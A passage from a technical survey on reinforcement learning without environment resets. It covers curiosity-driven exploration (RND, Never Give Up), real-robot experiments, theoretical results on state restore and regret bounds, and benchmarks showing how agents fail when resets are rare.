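However, this protection comes from the reset. In a game, death moves the agent from somewhere new to the place it knows best. A robot that breaks stays where it is. If it lies still in front of a blank wall, its curiosity reward will soon fall to almost nothing, but a damaged joint that jerks unpredictably could keep producing prediction errors, much like the television with random channels. The game agent also learns that death is boring by dying many times, but a robot that can break only once cannot learn this from experience in time to avoid breaking.

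Breaking something can also earn a curiosity bonus in itself, as when the robot arm smashes its first cup. The RND paper plots the bonus during one game of Montezuma's Revenge, and many of the spikes come when the character narrowly escapes danger, collects a new object or loses a life.

Burda and colleagues also describe a behaviour they call "dancing with skulls". Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states stay novel because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. If so, an agent that seeks novelty can be drawn towards hazards as well as away from death. In an emulator, the agent loses some lives this way, but it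 gets them back at the next restart.

### Parallel copies

Most of the RND experiments ran 128 copies of the game at once. They used 1.97 billion frames, or a little over a year of continuous play. Each copy restarts independently, so a death in one does not interrupt the others, and a single policy learns from all of them.

The copies matter because the bonus shrinks as the second network learns to match the first. The policy has to learn how to reach a new place before the reward for going there disappears, and more copies provide more examples in that time. The average score reached 7,570 with 32 copies and 10,070 with 1,024, although the larger experiment also used ten times as many frames. Reproducing the standard set-up on hardware would require 128 robots and a way to reset each one.

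### A memory that empties at every episode

RND's bonus for a place never recovers once the place has become familiar, which can cause the detachment that Go-Explore was meant to solve. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, addressed this with a memory that covers only the current episode. At each step, the program compares the current screen with those in memory and pays the agent

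r = 1 / (√ΣK + c)

Each K measures how similar the screen is to one of its ten nearest matches in memory, from almost 0 for a very different screen to 1 for an identical one. The tiny constant c prevents division by zero. If the memory holds four near-identical screens and the other six matches are very different, the sum is about 4 and the reward about 0.5. The program multiplies this reward by a factor between 1 and 5 that depends on RND's error, so that the agent earns more for places that are new to it over its whole life.

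The memory starts empty in every episode, so the agent is rewarded again the first time it enters a room in each new game, even if it has visited that room a thousand times before. This gives it a reason to keep travelling through familiar rooms to reach unfamiliar ones. On Pitfall, the agent crossed 14 rooms before it received its first points from the game, and it averaged 8,400 points without restoring any saved state. However, it needed 256 copies of the game and 35 billion frames, more than 18 years of play.

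The reset empties the memory and also puts the game back as it was. On a robot, emptying the memory would not undo changes to the world. If a program emptied the arm's memory every morning, the arm would again earn a reward for lifting the cup, but a cup it had broken the day before would still be broken.

An experiment in Montezuma's Revenge shows how much this can matter. The first level has four keys and six doors. Opening a door uses up a key, and the agent needs two keys for the last two doors, so opening the easy doors first can make it impossible to finish the level. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues kept the memory for three consecutive episodes instead of emptying it after each one. The agent then received less curiosity reward for repeating its earlier choices, and it used a different combination of keys and doors in each episode. Its average score rose from 14,660 in the first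 episode to 34,040 in the third, when it consistently reached the second level.

The agent could compare irreversible choices this way only because every restart gave it all the keys back. It also had hand-made information about its position, its room and how many keys it held. When it instead had to learn its own description of the screen, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues did not see it vary its choices across episodes.

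RND's tendency to draw agents toward danger may also have lowered scores on Pitfall, where a simpler version of the agent averaged 15,200 points without the RND factor and 9,400 with it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that RND-trained agents keep interacting with hazards when they should move on, and Pitfall has many hazards in every room. The evidence is weak, because there were only three runs of each version and the scores without RND varied widely. They also offer other explanations, such as the on-screen timer, which makes every moment look new.

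### Curiosity on physical robots

Researchers have also run curiosity methods on real robots, which have no restart. They have limited what the robots can do, had people put objects back, or chosen tasks in which little can go wrong.

In *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*, Frank, Leitner and colleagues (2014) used software to protect the iCub, a humanoid robot, while it explored. The curious agent chose a target pose, and a separate control program moved the robot towards it as if a spring were pulling it. The same program kept a geometric model of the robot and its surroundings and calculated forces that pushed the robot away from collisions and its joint limits. If the pose was unsafe, the robot stopped short of it, so the agent could try any command.

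Frank and colleagues report that the iCub's curiosity drew it to its own physical constraints as well as to the objects around it. RND agents are similarly drawn to skulls and laser gates, but the fence made the iCub's exploration harmless. Earlier experiments restricted robots' actions more tightly. Frank and colleagues describe a Sony AIBO robot dog that explored a playroom by choosing among ready-made behaviours, and a Katana arm that learned to build a block tower using pre-programmed pick-and-place movements.

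In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), a person provided the resets. Five networks predicted the result of each action, and a Sawyer robot arm earned a reward when their predictions differed. Every run began with three objects on a table, which a person replaced after 100 interactions, or sooner if no objects were left in front of the robot. After 700 interactions, the arm touched new objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions. Each action was a single push or grasp, so the arm did not have to learn a long sequence. The researchers also reset the table after every ten steps of the test.

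In *ALAN*, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) let a Franka arm explore two toy kitchens. The program removed the robot from the camera image and rewarded any visible change in the rest of the scene since the start of the attempt. It also rewarded actions whose effects on the scene were hard to predict. Each attempt lasted only 20 steps and began with the gripper near a chosen object, such as a knife, a pan or the handle of a toy fridge. The arm could return to that position on its own but could not always restore the kitchen. People stepped in when the knife or pan had fallen, and for safety.

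In fewer than 150 attempts, ALAN collected enough experience to pick up the knife and open a cabinet, a shelf and the fridge when shown a picture of the desired result. The Atari agents needed far more practice, and with so few attempts, occasional human help is practical. But because the arm was rewarded for visible change, it could get that reward by knocking the pan to the floor as well as by opening the cabinet.

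A robot that mostly looks around needs less help. In *COOL* (2026), Spot, a four-legged robot, explored a kitchen and three offices for a total of 4.5 hours, with charging breaks between runs. Its curiosity policy controlled when it stayed in a room and when it moved to another, and the robot spent more time in rooms where people were active. The task was to detect changes in the rooms, so the robot didn't need to move objects that someone would have to put back.

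Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced resets with curiosity. They point out that other laboratories had built special equipment for resets, including a second robot that picked up dropped balls. Their own three-fingered robotic hand switched between two policies. The first tried to complete a task, such as moving an object to a target position. After a fixed number of steps, the second took over and earned RND's bonus for putting the hand and the object into unfamiliar states. The first policy then had to complete the task from the state the second had left.

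RND scattered the object rather than returning it to a chosen starting position, as an ordinary reset would have. The hand therefore practised from many different positions, and it learned its tasks without human intervention. The method depends on the object staying within the hand's reach, because neither policy can bring it back if the curious policy pushes it too far away.

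## How much is a reset worth in theory?

Suppose an agent has to get through a chain of 20 steps. At each step it has two actions, one that moves it forward and one that sends it back to the start. It can see where it is, but it gets a reward only at the end. An attempt lasts until the agent makes a mistake or finishes. If it chooses at random, each attempt has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of reaching the end, so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average, or about 2.1 million actions.

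If a program can save the furthest state it has reached and reload it after every mistake, each step takes two tries on average, and the whole chain takes about 40.

An agent without saved states can do nearly as well if it remembers the way. After each mistake, it walks back along the steps it knows and tries again at the first one it doesn't. It still needs about 40 tries. It makes one mistake per step on average, so the walks add 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190 actions. Memory cuts the number of actions from 2.1 million to 230, and restoring states cuts it from 230 to 40. Most of the reduction comes from memory, but restoring helps more on longer chains and when known actions sometimes fail. With a 5% chance of slipping back to the start at each step, the agent would complete a 19-step walk only 38% of the time.

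If the wrong action is fatal, an agent with state restore still needs about 40 tries. An agent with memory and episode resets needs the same 230 actions and dies about 20 times. An agent with no resets gets one run and has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving it. Memory cannot help this agent, because it can learn which action is fatal only by dying.

Neural networks retain routes less reliably than the agent in this example, so restoring a saved state can matter more in practice. Yin and colleagues tested a program that sometimes begins at the ordinary start and otherwise loads a saved state whose estimated value is uncertain. With this help, many agents could easily solve Deep Sea, a chain-like test task on which they earned no reward with episode resets alone.

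### Why going back to the start can speed up learning

In the chain, going back to the start only loses progress. In an open space it can help, because an agent that has wandered away from the goal may be closer to it after a reset. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) sent learning agents back to the start at random moments and let them keep what they had learned. On a large grid, moderate reset rates shortened the time to learn a good route. The speed-up was greater than for a random walker that learned nothing, so faster searching could not explain all of it.

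The rest came from how these agents learn. When an agent first reaches the goal, it raises the value of the state just before the goal. Later visits pass that value back towards the start, one state at a time. Resets cut off long, winding attempts, so the successful ones are more direct and each carries the value closer to the start. In a second task, with a cliff beside the route, frequent resets slowed the random walker but still sped up learning.

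The benefit of resets depends on how hard the reward is to find. In a third task, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Moderate reset rates helped when Zhou and colleagues deepened the valley and rewarded only the escape, but very frequent resets stopped the car from building momentum. Resets brought no improvement with the ordinary valley, or with a small penalty at every step to guide the learning.

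### Sampling the same moment twice

Unlike memory or walking back, state restore also lets an agent sample several independent outcomes of the same action in exactly the same state. This solves the *double-sampling problem*.

Many algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The correct function, Q*, satisfies

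Q*(s, a) = average of [ r + max Q*(s′, a′) ]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The average is over everything that might happen next. An algorithm can therefore test a candidate function by checking how far its left side is from its right side, a gap known as the Bellman error.

The test goes wrong when the algorithm observes only one outcome. Suppose the robot arm tries a grip that catches the cup half the time. If it does, the arm gets a reward of 1 a step later. Otherwise the cup slips and the arm gets nothing. The correct value function assigns 0.5 to the grip, 1 to the held cup and 0 to the slipped cup. A wrong function assigns them 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25.

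The correct function predicts 0.5 for the grip, and the value that follows is either 1 or 0, so its squared error is always 0.25. It makes no error at the next step. The wrong function has a squared error of 0.0625 at each of the two steps, for a total of 0.125. An algorithm that minimises this total selects the wrong function, because the total counts chance variation in the outcome as error in the correct one.

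With two independent outcomes from the same state, the algorithm can remove the bias by multiplying the two errors instead of squaring one. The problem is named for this need for a second sample. For the correct function, the product is 0.25 when the outcomes agree and −0.25 when they differ, so it averages zero. Without state restore, however, the agent may never get a second outcome from the same state.

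SimGolf, an algorithm from Mhammedi and colleagues, restores the states it has visited and samples many next states from each. Averaging 100 outcomes of the grip would reduce the correct function's expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.0025, while the wrong function's error would stay above 0.06.

SimGolf starts with a set of candidate functions and uses these tests to discard the ones that fit badly. In each round it picks the remaining candidate that predicts the most reward and follows the corresponding policy. If the policy doesn't do well, the new data count against that candidate.

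Earlier algorithms for the same class of environments avoided the double-sampling problem by assuming *Bellman completeness*, which means that for every function in the candidate set, the set also contains the function produced by looking one step ahead with it. Adding candidates doesn't necessarily make this assumption true, because each new candidate has its own look-ahead function, which must also be in the set. SimGolf needs only *Q\*-realizability*, which means that the set contains Q\*.

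It also needs the environment to have low *coverability*, a measure of how many different situations policies can lead to. Coverability is the smallest number C for which every step has some fixed mixture of states and actions such that no policy produces any state-action pair more than C times as often as the mixture does. If each step has four possible states and two actions, an even mixture gives each pair a share of 1/8, so C is at most 8. But if every sequence of 20 two-way choices leads to a different place, there are 1,048,576 places, and C is at least that large because for each place there is a policy that always reaches it. The algorithm doesn't have to know the mixtures.

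Under these two conditions, the number of episodes SimGolf needs is at most about

H⁵ C² log(|𝒬|/δ) / ε⁴

apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, |𝒬| is the number of candidate functions, ε is the permitted shortfall in reward, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The number of states does not appear, so the guarantee can apply to camera images. But the bound grows quickly: halving the permitted shortfall multiplies it by 16, and doubling the length of the episode multiplies it by at least 32. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that the same two conditions are not enough with episode resets alone, but they did not prove it.

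### Backgrounds the agent cannot affect

The result matters most for *exogenous block* problems. In these, a small hidden state responds to the agent's actions, while a second hidden state changes by itself. The agent sees an image that mixes the two, such as a photo of a robot arm in front of a window with traffic outside. The image always contains enough information to work out the state the agent controls, but the agent doesn't know how to do this.

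The traffic can produce an unlimited number of images, so counting visits to images is useless. But coverability is at most the number of controllable states times the number of actions, however complicated the traffic is. Mhammedi and colleagues used this to show for the first time that agents with state restore can learn such problems in their general form, provided they start with a set of possible image decoders that includes a correct one. Earlier methods needed further restrictions, such as no randomness in how the controllable part responds to actions. Pathak and colleagues' curiosity method was also meant to ignore leaves in a breeze, but it had no such guarantee.

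The proof for SimGolf is about how much data an agent needs, but nobody knows how to run the algorithm's search over all the candidate functions efficiently. Mhammedi and colleagues therefore offer RVFS, an algorithm that needs less computation. It keeps a small collection of saved states and actions and continues from them to check whether its value estimates still hold. When a check fails, it adds that state to the collection and fits the estimates again. RVFS requires stronger assumptions, including one that a single mixture covers everywhere that any one action can lead.

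Restoring can also make the computation easier. In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) studied block problems without the independent background, in which the agent must learn to reach every hidden state. They found that an algorithm with only episode resets must be able to learn predictions from pairs of images, such as which action led from one to the other, while for one that can restore states, predictions from single images are enough. Earlier work had given cryptographic evidence that single images are not enough without restoring.

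Language models have this kind of access automatically while they are learning to write text. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) points out that the state is just the prompt and the text so far, so feeding an earlier portion back into the model restores that earlier state exactly.

### When restoring does not help

Saved states are of little use to an agent that cannot tell which ones are worth restoring. In the 20-step chain, the agent can see how far it has got. Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied a version that hides this. Every action, right or wrong, leads to an image the agent has probably never seen. One wrong action makes the attempt fail, but the agent finds out only at the end, when it receives no reward.

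A learner choosing from a list of policies can provably need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the chain, even if it can set any state at will. The proof uses a chain in which the wrong path has far more images than the right one. For 20 steps, the wrong path would have about a trillion images and the right one about a million, so an image picked at random would almost always belong to the wrong path.

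This is compatible with the SimGolf result, even though the hidden chain has a coverability of only 2, because the learners start with different information. SimGolf starts with a manageable set of value functions that includes the correct one, which helps it identify promising states in a way that a list of policies can't. In practice, Go-Explore's cells and GowU's novelty scores have a similar role, since the program uses them to choose which saved states to continue from.

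Supplied starting points alone do not solve the problem either. Krishnamurthy and colleagues constructed a case in which some of the supplied states can never occur in a normal attempt, and their misleading rewards exactly cancel the useful ones. An agent can learn efficiently in block problems if it has both good starting points and state restore. It starts near the end of the task, repeats actions from the same image to find out what kind of state the image shows, and then works backwards, as Go-Explore's second phase does.

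### The price of one unbroken run

An agent in one unbroken run has to make every journey back itself. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how long these journeys can be by the *diameter* D of an environment:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of [ min over π of E[T(s → s′ | π)] ]

The diameter D is the longest average travel time from any state to any other, using the policy π that is fastest for each pair. In the 20-step chain, where one action leads back to the start from the end too, the diameter is 20.

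Their algorithm, UCRL2, counts how often each action has led to each state and works out which models of the environment fit the counts. It chooses the model that allows the highest average reward and follows the best policy for that model. It revises the model once the number of times it has used some action in some state has doubled since the last revision. Jaksch and colleagues call the stretches between revisions episodes, but nothing resets the environment.

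They judge the algorithm by its *regret*, the reward it misses during learning compared with the best possible policy. After T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

34 · D · S · √(A T log(T/δ))

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Regret grows roughly with the square root of time, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can do better on every such environment than a regret of about 0.015 · √(DSAT). Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, report an algorithm that matches this limit up to logarithmic factors. On that measure, an environment in which journeys take four times as long costs the learner about twice as much reward.

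These formulas describe how learning time grows but are poor estimates of its actual length. For the 20-step chain, UCRL2 guarantees an average loss below 0.01 per step, with 95% confidence, only after about 300 trillion steps. The agent that remembered its way needed 230 actions. The guarantee is much weaker because it covers every environment of the same size and diameter, including ones where actions have random results.

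If the wrong action is fatal, no policy can return the agent to its earlier states, so the diameter is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Jaksch and colleagues write that a finite diameter seems necessary for a useful bound on any algorithm. In practice, UCRL2's optimism would make this worse, because the algorithm can treat an action as promising until it has tried it.

### Finding out where you are

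The agent in UCRL2 always observes its current state. An agent that can't do this may also be unable to tell when it has returned to a place where it can repeat an experiment. Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, solved this problem for finite automata, which have a limited number of states and no randomness. The learner sees an output from each state, but different states can have the same output.

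A *homing sequence* is a fixed list of actions whose outputs reveal where the learner has ended up. For example, suppose a robot is in one of four rooms arranged in a circle, identical except that one has a red lamp. The robot doesn't know which room it is in, so it moves clockwise three times and notes when it sees the lamp. If it sees the lamp after the second move, it must now be one room past it. The robot does not always finish in the same room, but whenever it sees the same pattern, it has finished in the same room as before, so it can compare experiments as if someone had reset it.

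The learner also has to discover a homing sequence for an automaton it hasn't yet learned. Rivest and Schapire's general method relies on a teacher, who supplies a counterexample when the learner's model is wrong. The time needed then grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton and the length of the longest counterexample. They needed no teacher for *permutation automata*, in which no action takes two different states to the same one, so repeating any action eventually returns the automaton to the state it started in.

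Ron and Rubinfeld (1997), in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time*, removed the teacher for a wider class of automata. Their running time depends on the *cover time*, the number of steps a random walk needs to have at least an even chance of visiting every state, wherever it starts. This can be far larger than the diameter. The 20-step chain has a diameter of 20 but a cover time of well over a million steps. They also cite Dana Angluin's 1981 result that if every state looks the same except the last, a learner needs exponential time even with resets to the start.

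*Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2005) extended the idea to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard model of environments with randomness and hidden states. The agent can no longer hope to know exactly which state it is in, so it uses an approximate reset. It acts in a way that gradually reduces the effect of its starting point, until its probability of being in any given state is nearly the same wherever it began.

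Acting at random always works eventually, provided the agent sometimes skips a turn so that it doesn't keep alternating between the same states. If one round halves the largest possible difference between two starting points, ten rounds reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original size. The agent performs these rounds before every trial of a policy, to make the trials comparable, and between runs of the best policy it has found.

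The share of time spent on homing becomes negligible as the runs get longer. If a round of homing takes 20 steps, the agent might spend 200 steps homing for every 1,024 steps of useful work, and later 400 for every million or so. Its average reward therefore approaches the best possible. The learning time does not depend on the number of hidden states, but for the faster of the two algorithms it grows exponentially with the time the best policy needs to get close to its long-run average reward.

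All these methods for a single run require that the agent can return to states it has left. UCRL2 needs a finite diameter, and Ron and Rubinfeld need a random walk that can reach every state from every other. A robot can use a homing sequence to learn that it has gone through a one-way door, but not to get back through it. Even-Dar and colleagues assume only that the environment is connected, and say that otherwise the most one could hope for is the best average reward within one connected part. Once an arm has broken the only cup it could put on the shelf, the best average reward in the part it can still reach is zero.

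## What goes wrong when resets are taken away?

In theory, an agent can learn in one unbroken run as long as it can return to the states it has left, but in experiments, agents that use neural networks often fail to learn even when they can return. The clearest evidence comes from studies that train the same algorithm on the same simulated task and change only how often the environment resets.

### A running cheetah and a swimming fish

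Sharma and colleagues began with two simple simulated animals, a cheetah that has to run across an endless plain and a fish that has to swim to a target. They trained both with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and varied the gap between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps.

The gap shouldn't matter to the cheetah, which can practise running equally well anywhere on the plain. Yet its performance fell drastically as resets became rarer. Sharma and colleagues blame the way SAC learns the value of each action. It moves its estimate towards

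r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the next step. That estimate depends on the one after it, and so on until the next reset. With 100,000 steps between resets, the chain has 100,000 links, and learning becomes unstable.

They cut the chain by using r alone as the target at every thousandth step, as if the episode ended there, although the cheetah keeps running. This target is wrong but does little harm. If the cheetah earned a reward of 1 at every step and γ were 0.99, the correct value would be 100 everywhere. The cuts would lower it to about 91 everywhere, which hardly affects the choice between actions. With this change, the cheetah learned well again.

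The fish did not, but its performance still got worse as resets became rarer, because it had to leave the target before it could practise reaching it again. Leaving meant giving up reward, since the fish earns the most by staying at the target. Frequent resets had been moving it away without that loss.

Wan and colleagues describe another problem with values in long runs. If every state is worth about 100 and a good action adds only 0.5, small errors in the network's estimate of the 100 can hide the 0.5. They subtracted a running estimate of the average reward from every reward, which removes much of the value that all states share. This improved or roughly maintained the results of every algorithm they tested. Like the cut chain, this method changes the learning rule but doesn't reset the agent.

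### Closing a door and inserting a peg

The fish's problem also appears in EARL, Sharma and colleagues' benchmark. In two of its six tasks, a simulated robot arm has to close a door or put a peg in a hole, and it earns a reward only while the door is closed or the peg is in place. Every learner gets a few demonstrations of how to do the task and how to undo it. The table gives the average final score over five training runs, where 1.00 is perfect.

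| Training method | Steps between resets (door / peg) | Door | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, frequent resets | 300 / 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary learning, rare resets | 200,000 / 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With a policy that returns to the start | 200,000 / 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| With a policy that seeks novelty | 200,000 / 100,000 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

The ordinary learner with rare resets already had the fix that worked for the cheetah, so long chains of updates are unlikely to explain why it scored zero. Adding a second policy that provides new starting positions can solve the door task, but neither version in the table made any progress on the peg task.

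The ordinary learner could have closed the door during training and still scored 0.00 on it later. Its average training reward was 0.373 per step, about as much as the 0.329 collected by the learner that returned to the start and later scored 1.00. Once the door was closed, the ordinary learner could keep earning reward by leaving it closed. It had no reason to open the door again, so it got little practice at closing it. The Stanford AI Lab describes this in its account of the benchmark as loitering around high-reward states.

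### Getting stuck and wandering off

An agent that does move away from the goal can end up in places where practice isn't useful. Sharma and colleagues compared the states agents visited with frequent resets and with a learned return policy. Resets kept the agents near the start and the goal. Without them, the gripper in the mug task drifted towards the corners of the table, a four-legged robot wandered far from the places it was supposed to reach, and the peg stayed around the box it was meant to go into. The agents therefore got less experience of the situations their final policies would have to handle.

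Wan and colleagues found two opposite versions of this problem. They trained four standard algorithms on five simulated tasks, chosen or altered so that an agent could recover from bad states. They then added random resets with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.01 per step.

In one task, a humanoid lying on the ground has to stand up. Without resets, the humanoid spent a long time in a small set of low positions when trained with one of the algorithms, which did not explore enough to get it out of them. Occasional resets moved the humanoid to other positions.

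In another task, a snake-like swimmer has to move forward. Without resets, it explored too widely. The angle of its front segment drifted from 0 to about −50 radians, or eight full turns, in the first million steps. The segment was not pointing in any new physical direction, but the neural network kept receiving angle values that were new to it. Wan and colleagues converted every angle to the equivalent value within a single turn, which doesn't change the physics. For three of the algorithms, the advantage over random behaviour became between about 4 and 17 times as large. Resets had therefore helped the swimmer largely by keeping its observations within a familiar range.

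The effect of resets varied across the other tasks. Resets made almost no difference when an arm had to push an object to a target, because the arm kept encountering new object positions without them.

### A world that changes by itself

In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) compared agents trained with and without resets. In one task, an agent on a small grid, which sees only the squares around it, has to find lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad. It earns a reward only for a finished salad. An agent trained with resets at least every 200 steps solved 12% of the test cases. The agent trained without resets solved 0%, and it often got stuck in corners or in areas with no ingredients.

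Co-Reyes and colleagues then made ingredients grow in random places more often during training, but still tested the agent in the original, static version. The agent now solved 70% of the test cases without resets and 95% with them. The changing world helped this agent more than resets did, probably because new ingredients kept giving it new situations to learn from, even when it behaved badly. When the world changed too often, however, the agent could no longer plan a long sequence of actions and did worse.

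Rewarding curiosity did not fully make up for the lack of resets. In a related task, the agent had to collect wood and metal from other workers and make an axe. It still struggled when it had RND's novelty reward but no resets or extra movement in the environment.

### Resetting only the robot's body

A reset can matter even when there is no object to put back. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) trained a simulated two-joint arm to bring its fingertip to a target and slow down there. The arm earned 100 points each time it succeeded, and the target moved only then. With resets, the arm returned to its starting pose every 50 steps, but the target stayed where it was.

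Without these resets, most of the ten runs learned much more slowly or failed. The arm often stayed still for long periods or got stuck at the limit of its base joint, although it could physically have moved away at any time.

Farrahi and Mahmood looked for the cause by changing the network that estimates the value of actions. When they gave it new random weights at every step, the arm kept moving enough to find targets. With fixed random weights, the arm found none in the second half of the test, and a network that learned normally did no better. In the version published in 2026, they conclude that slowly changing values can keep an agent committed to the same unhelpful behaviour, which a timed reset interrupts.

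Two changes restored the lost performance in simulation. One normalised the signals inside the value network, and the other made the agent's actions more random whenever its average reward stopped rising. RND also worked, but more slowly. On a real robot arm, normalisation repeatedly caused emergency stops, and the agent learned only with the extra randomness on its own. That test had just one run per method.

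Removing timed resets did not cause failure in five other tasks with sparse rewards or in two walking tasks, although the simulator still put the walking robots back on their feet when they fell. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, SAC learned a similar arm task without resets in most runs. Their target moved every 50 steps whether or not the arm had reached it, which may have helped in the same way as the growing vegetables, but their reward was also different.

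### Current robot models and limited resets

Most of these agents started with no skills. Many current robots use a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model has already learned from many human demonstrations, so it might depend less on resets.

The March 2026 version of *CRONOS* tested the effect of less frequent resets on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, using four simulated tasks such as putting a ketchup bottle on a plate. After 1.3 million steps of further training, OpenVLA succeeded 89.7% of the time if the scene had been reset before every 80-step attempt, but only 2.3% of the time if it had been reset once every 16 attempts.

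Much of the loss came from the arm's position. The demonstrations usually began with the arm in the same pose, whereas without resets each attempt began wherever the last one had finished. Moving only the arm back to its usual pose, which a real robot can do without help, raised success by 30.3 percentage points, to 32.6%. Using more of the scene resets early in training raised success further, to 57.8%.

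*CRONOS* also compares methods under a fixed budget of resets, as when human help is scarce. With 8,000 resets, resetting every 320 steps gave a success rate 38 percentage points higher than resetting every 80. Resetting every 80 steps uses up the resets after 640,000 steps of practice, while resetting every 320 makes them last for 2.56 million. Frequent resets do better when practice is limited and resets are not, but when each reset needs a person, they can be a poor use of that person's time.

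The November 2026 version of *CRONOS* expanded the test to 16 tasks in four scenes and added a second model, SpatialVLA. In this version, the arm was not moved back between attempts.

| Steps between scene resets | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65% | 65% |
| 320 | 37% | 25% |
| 2,560 | 0% | 2% |

During SpatialVLA's training, success was highest just after a reset, then declined as objects scattered and moved out of the arm's reach. Once that happened, the model could earn no reward and had nothing useful to learn from. With the arm returning to its usual pose and a scene reset every 2,560 steps, SpatialVLA reached 14% success. When the simulator also reset any scene in which an object had fallen or moved out of reach, it reached 64%.

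In the March experiments, a similar rule used 6,000 resets instead of 2,000 and added only 7.1 percentage points. In the November experiments, it was still the best choice when every method had 1,000 resets. But the rule uses the exact positions of objects from the simulator, which a real robot would have to work out from its cameras.

### Better policies from fewer resets

Frequent resets also have a disadvantage: they keep returning the agent to the same few situations, so its policy may cope badly with others. Sharma and colleagues took policies that had learned to move a mug around a table and started them from positions spread evenly over the possible range, instead of the usual ones. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while two policies trained with rare resets lost 2% and 14.3%. The comparison covers a single task, and only agents that had managed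 to learn it.

The robot models showed a smaller effect in the same direction. In the November version of *CRONOS*, both models handled overlapping or cluttered objects better after training with a reset every 320 steps instead of every 80. SpatialVLA's success rate with overlapping objects rose from 55.2% to 64.3%, and OpenVLA's from 55.4% to 59.3%.

The difference was larger when a model had to do four tasks in a row. On the second task, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time after training with fewer resets and 26% after training with a reset before every attempt. The model trained with more resets had learned only from tidy scenes, but it had to start the second task in whatever scene it had left after the first.

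Resets can also take an agent away from the situation it needs to practise. Simulated robots that learn to drive around obstacles normally start again after every collision. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reset the robot only after its second collision, which gave it another try at the difficult spot. It reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than with immediate resets. When allowed 50 collisions, it did worse than with immediate resets, probably because its memory filled with nearly identical crashes.

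### Six separate failures

"Learning without resets" therefore covers several different problems. The table describes each problem for the arm that has to put a cup on a shelf, and lists the simulator feature that normally prevents it.

| Failure | Example | What prevents it in a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot return | It once held the cup near the shelf but doesn't know how to get back there | State restore |
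| It cannot repeat a lucky sequence | It balanced the cup once and cannot do it again | State restore |
| It cannot discard a bad branch | It has knocked the cup over and must continue from there | Episode resets or state restore |
| It cannot run copies in parallel | It has one body and one cup | Running many copies of the simulator |
| It drifts | It spends its time in a corner, far from the cup and the shelf | Episode resets |
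| It does lasting damage | It breaks the cup or its own gripper | Episode resets or state restore |

The experiments in this section mainly measure drift and bad branches. They compare frequent episode resets with rare ones, and the agent cannot restore a promising state halfway through a task in either case. Evidence for the first two failures comes from comparisons such as the one on Go-Explore's shelf task, where agents seldom repeated a grasp they had discovered.

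An agent also has to recognise a bad branch before it can discard it. Wan and colleagues let agents decide when to reset. In many cases this worked about as well as automatic resets, and sometimes better. But when a humanoid robot had to learn to run, all four algorithms they tested did considerably worse than when the robot was reset automatically after a fall.

Lasting damage is almost absent from these benchmarks. The March version of *CRONOS* has no tasks in which a robot can spill a liquid or break an object, and the Stanford AI Lab lists irreversible states among the challenges that EARL does not cover. The measured losses therefore leave out one of the main consequences of mistakes on a real robot, including mistakes that need human rescue.

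### How long would one robot need?

A single robot also gathers experience more slowly than a simulator. In the simulated shelf task, Go-Explore's exploration took no more than 20 million frames, while PPO failed after a billion. If a real arm took one action per frame, at an assumed 10 actions a second without a break, Go-Explore's exploration would take at most about 23 days and PPO's failed attempt about 3.2 years.

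Resetting every 300 steps would mean about 67,000 resets over 20 million steps. If a helper took 20 seconds for each, the resets would add another 15 days of work, day and night.

Running copies in parallel makes much of this time easy to overlook. *CRONOS* trains with 64 simulated scenes at once. At 10 actions a second, 1.3 million steps would take one robot 36 hours, but 64 robots could share them in 34 minutes. The longest gap between resets in its experiments, 2,560 steps, would last about four minutes for each robot, while EARL's gaps would last between about 3 and 11 hours. So current robot models failed in *CRONOS* even though they were reset far more often than EARL's agents.

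More robots could shorten the wait if they didn't need constant attention. In one data-collection project, people supervised 13 robots for 17 months and recorded 130,000 demonstrations. The Stanford AI Lab calculated that the same robots, working without interruption at three actions a second, could have made about 17 million attempts of 100 steps each. That total of 1.7 billion actions is comparable to the amount of practice behind the Atari results, but the robots could reach it only if they never had to wait for a person to put something back.

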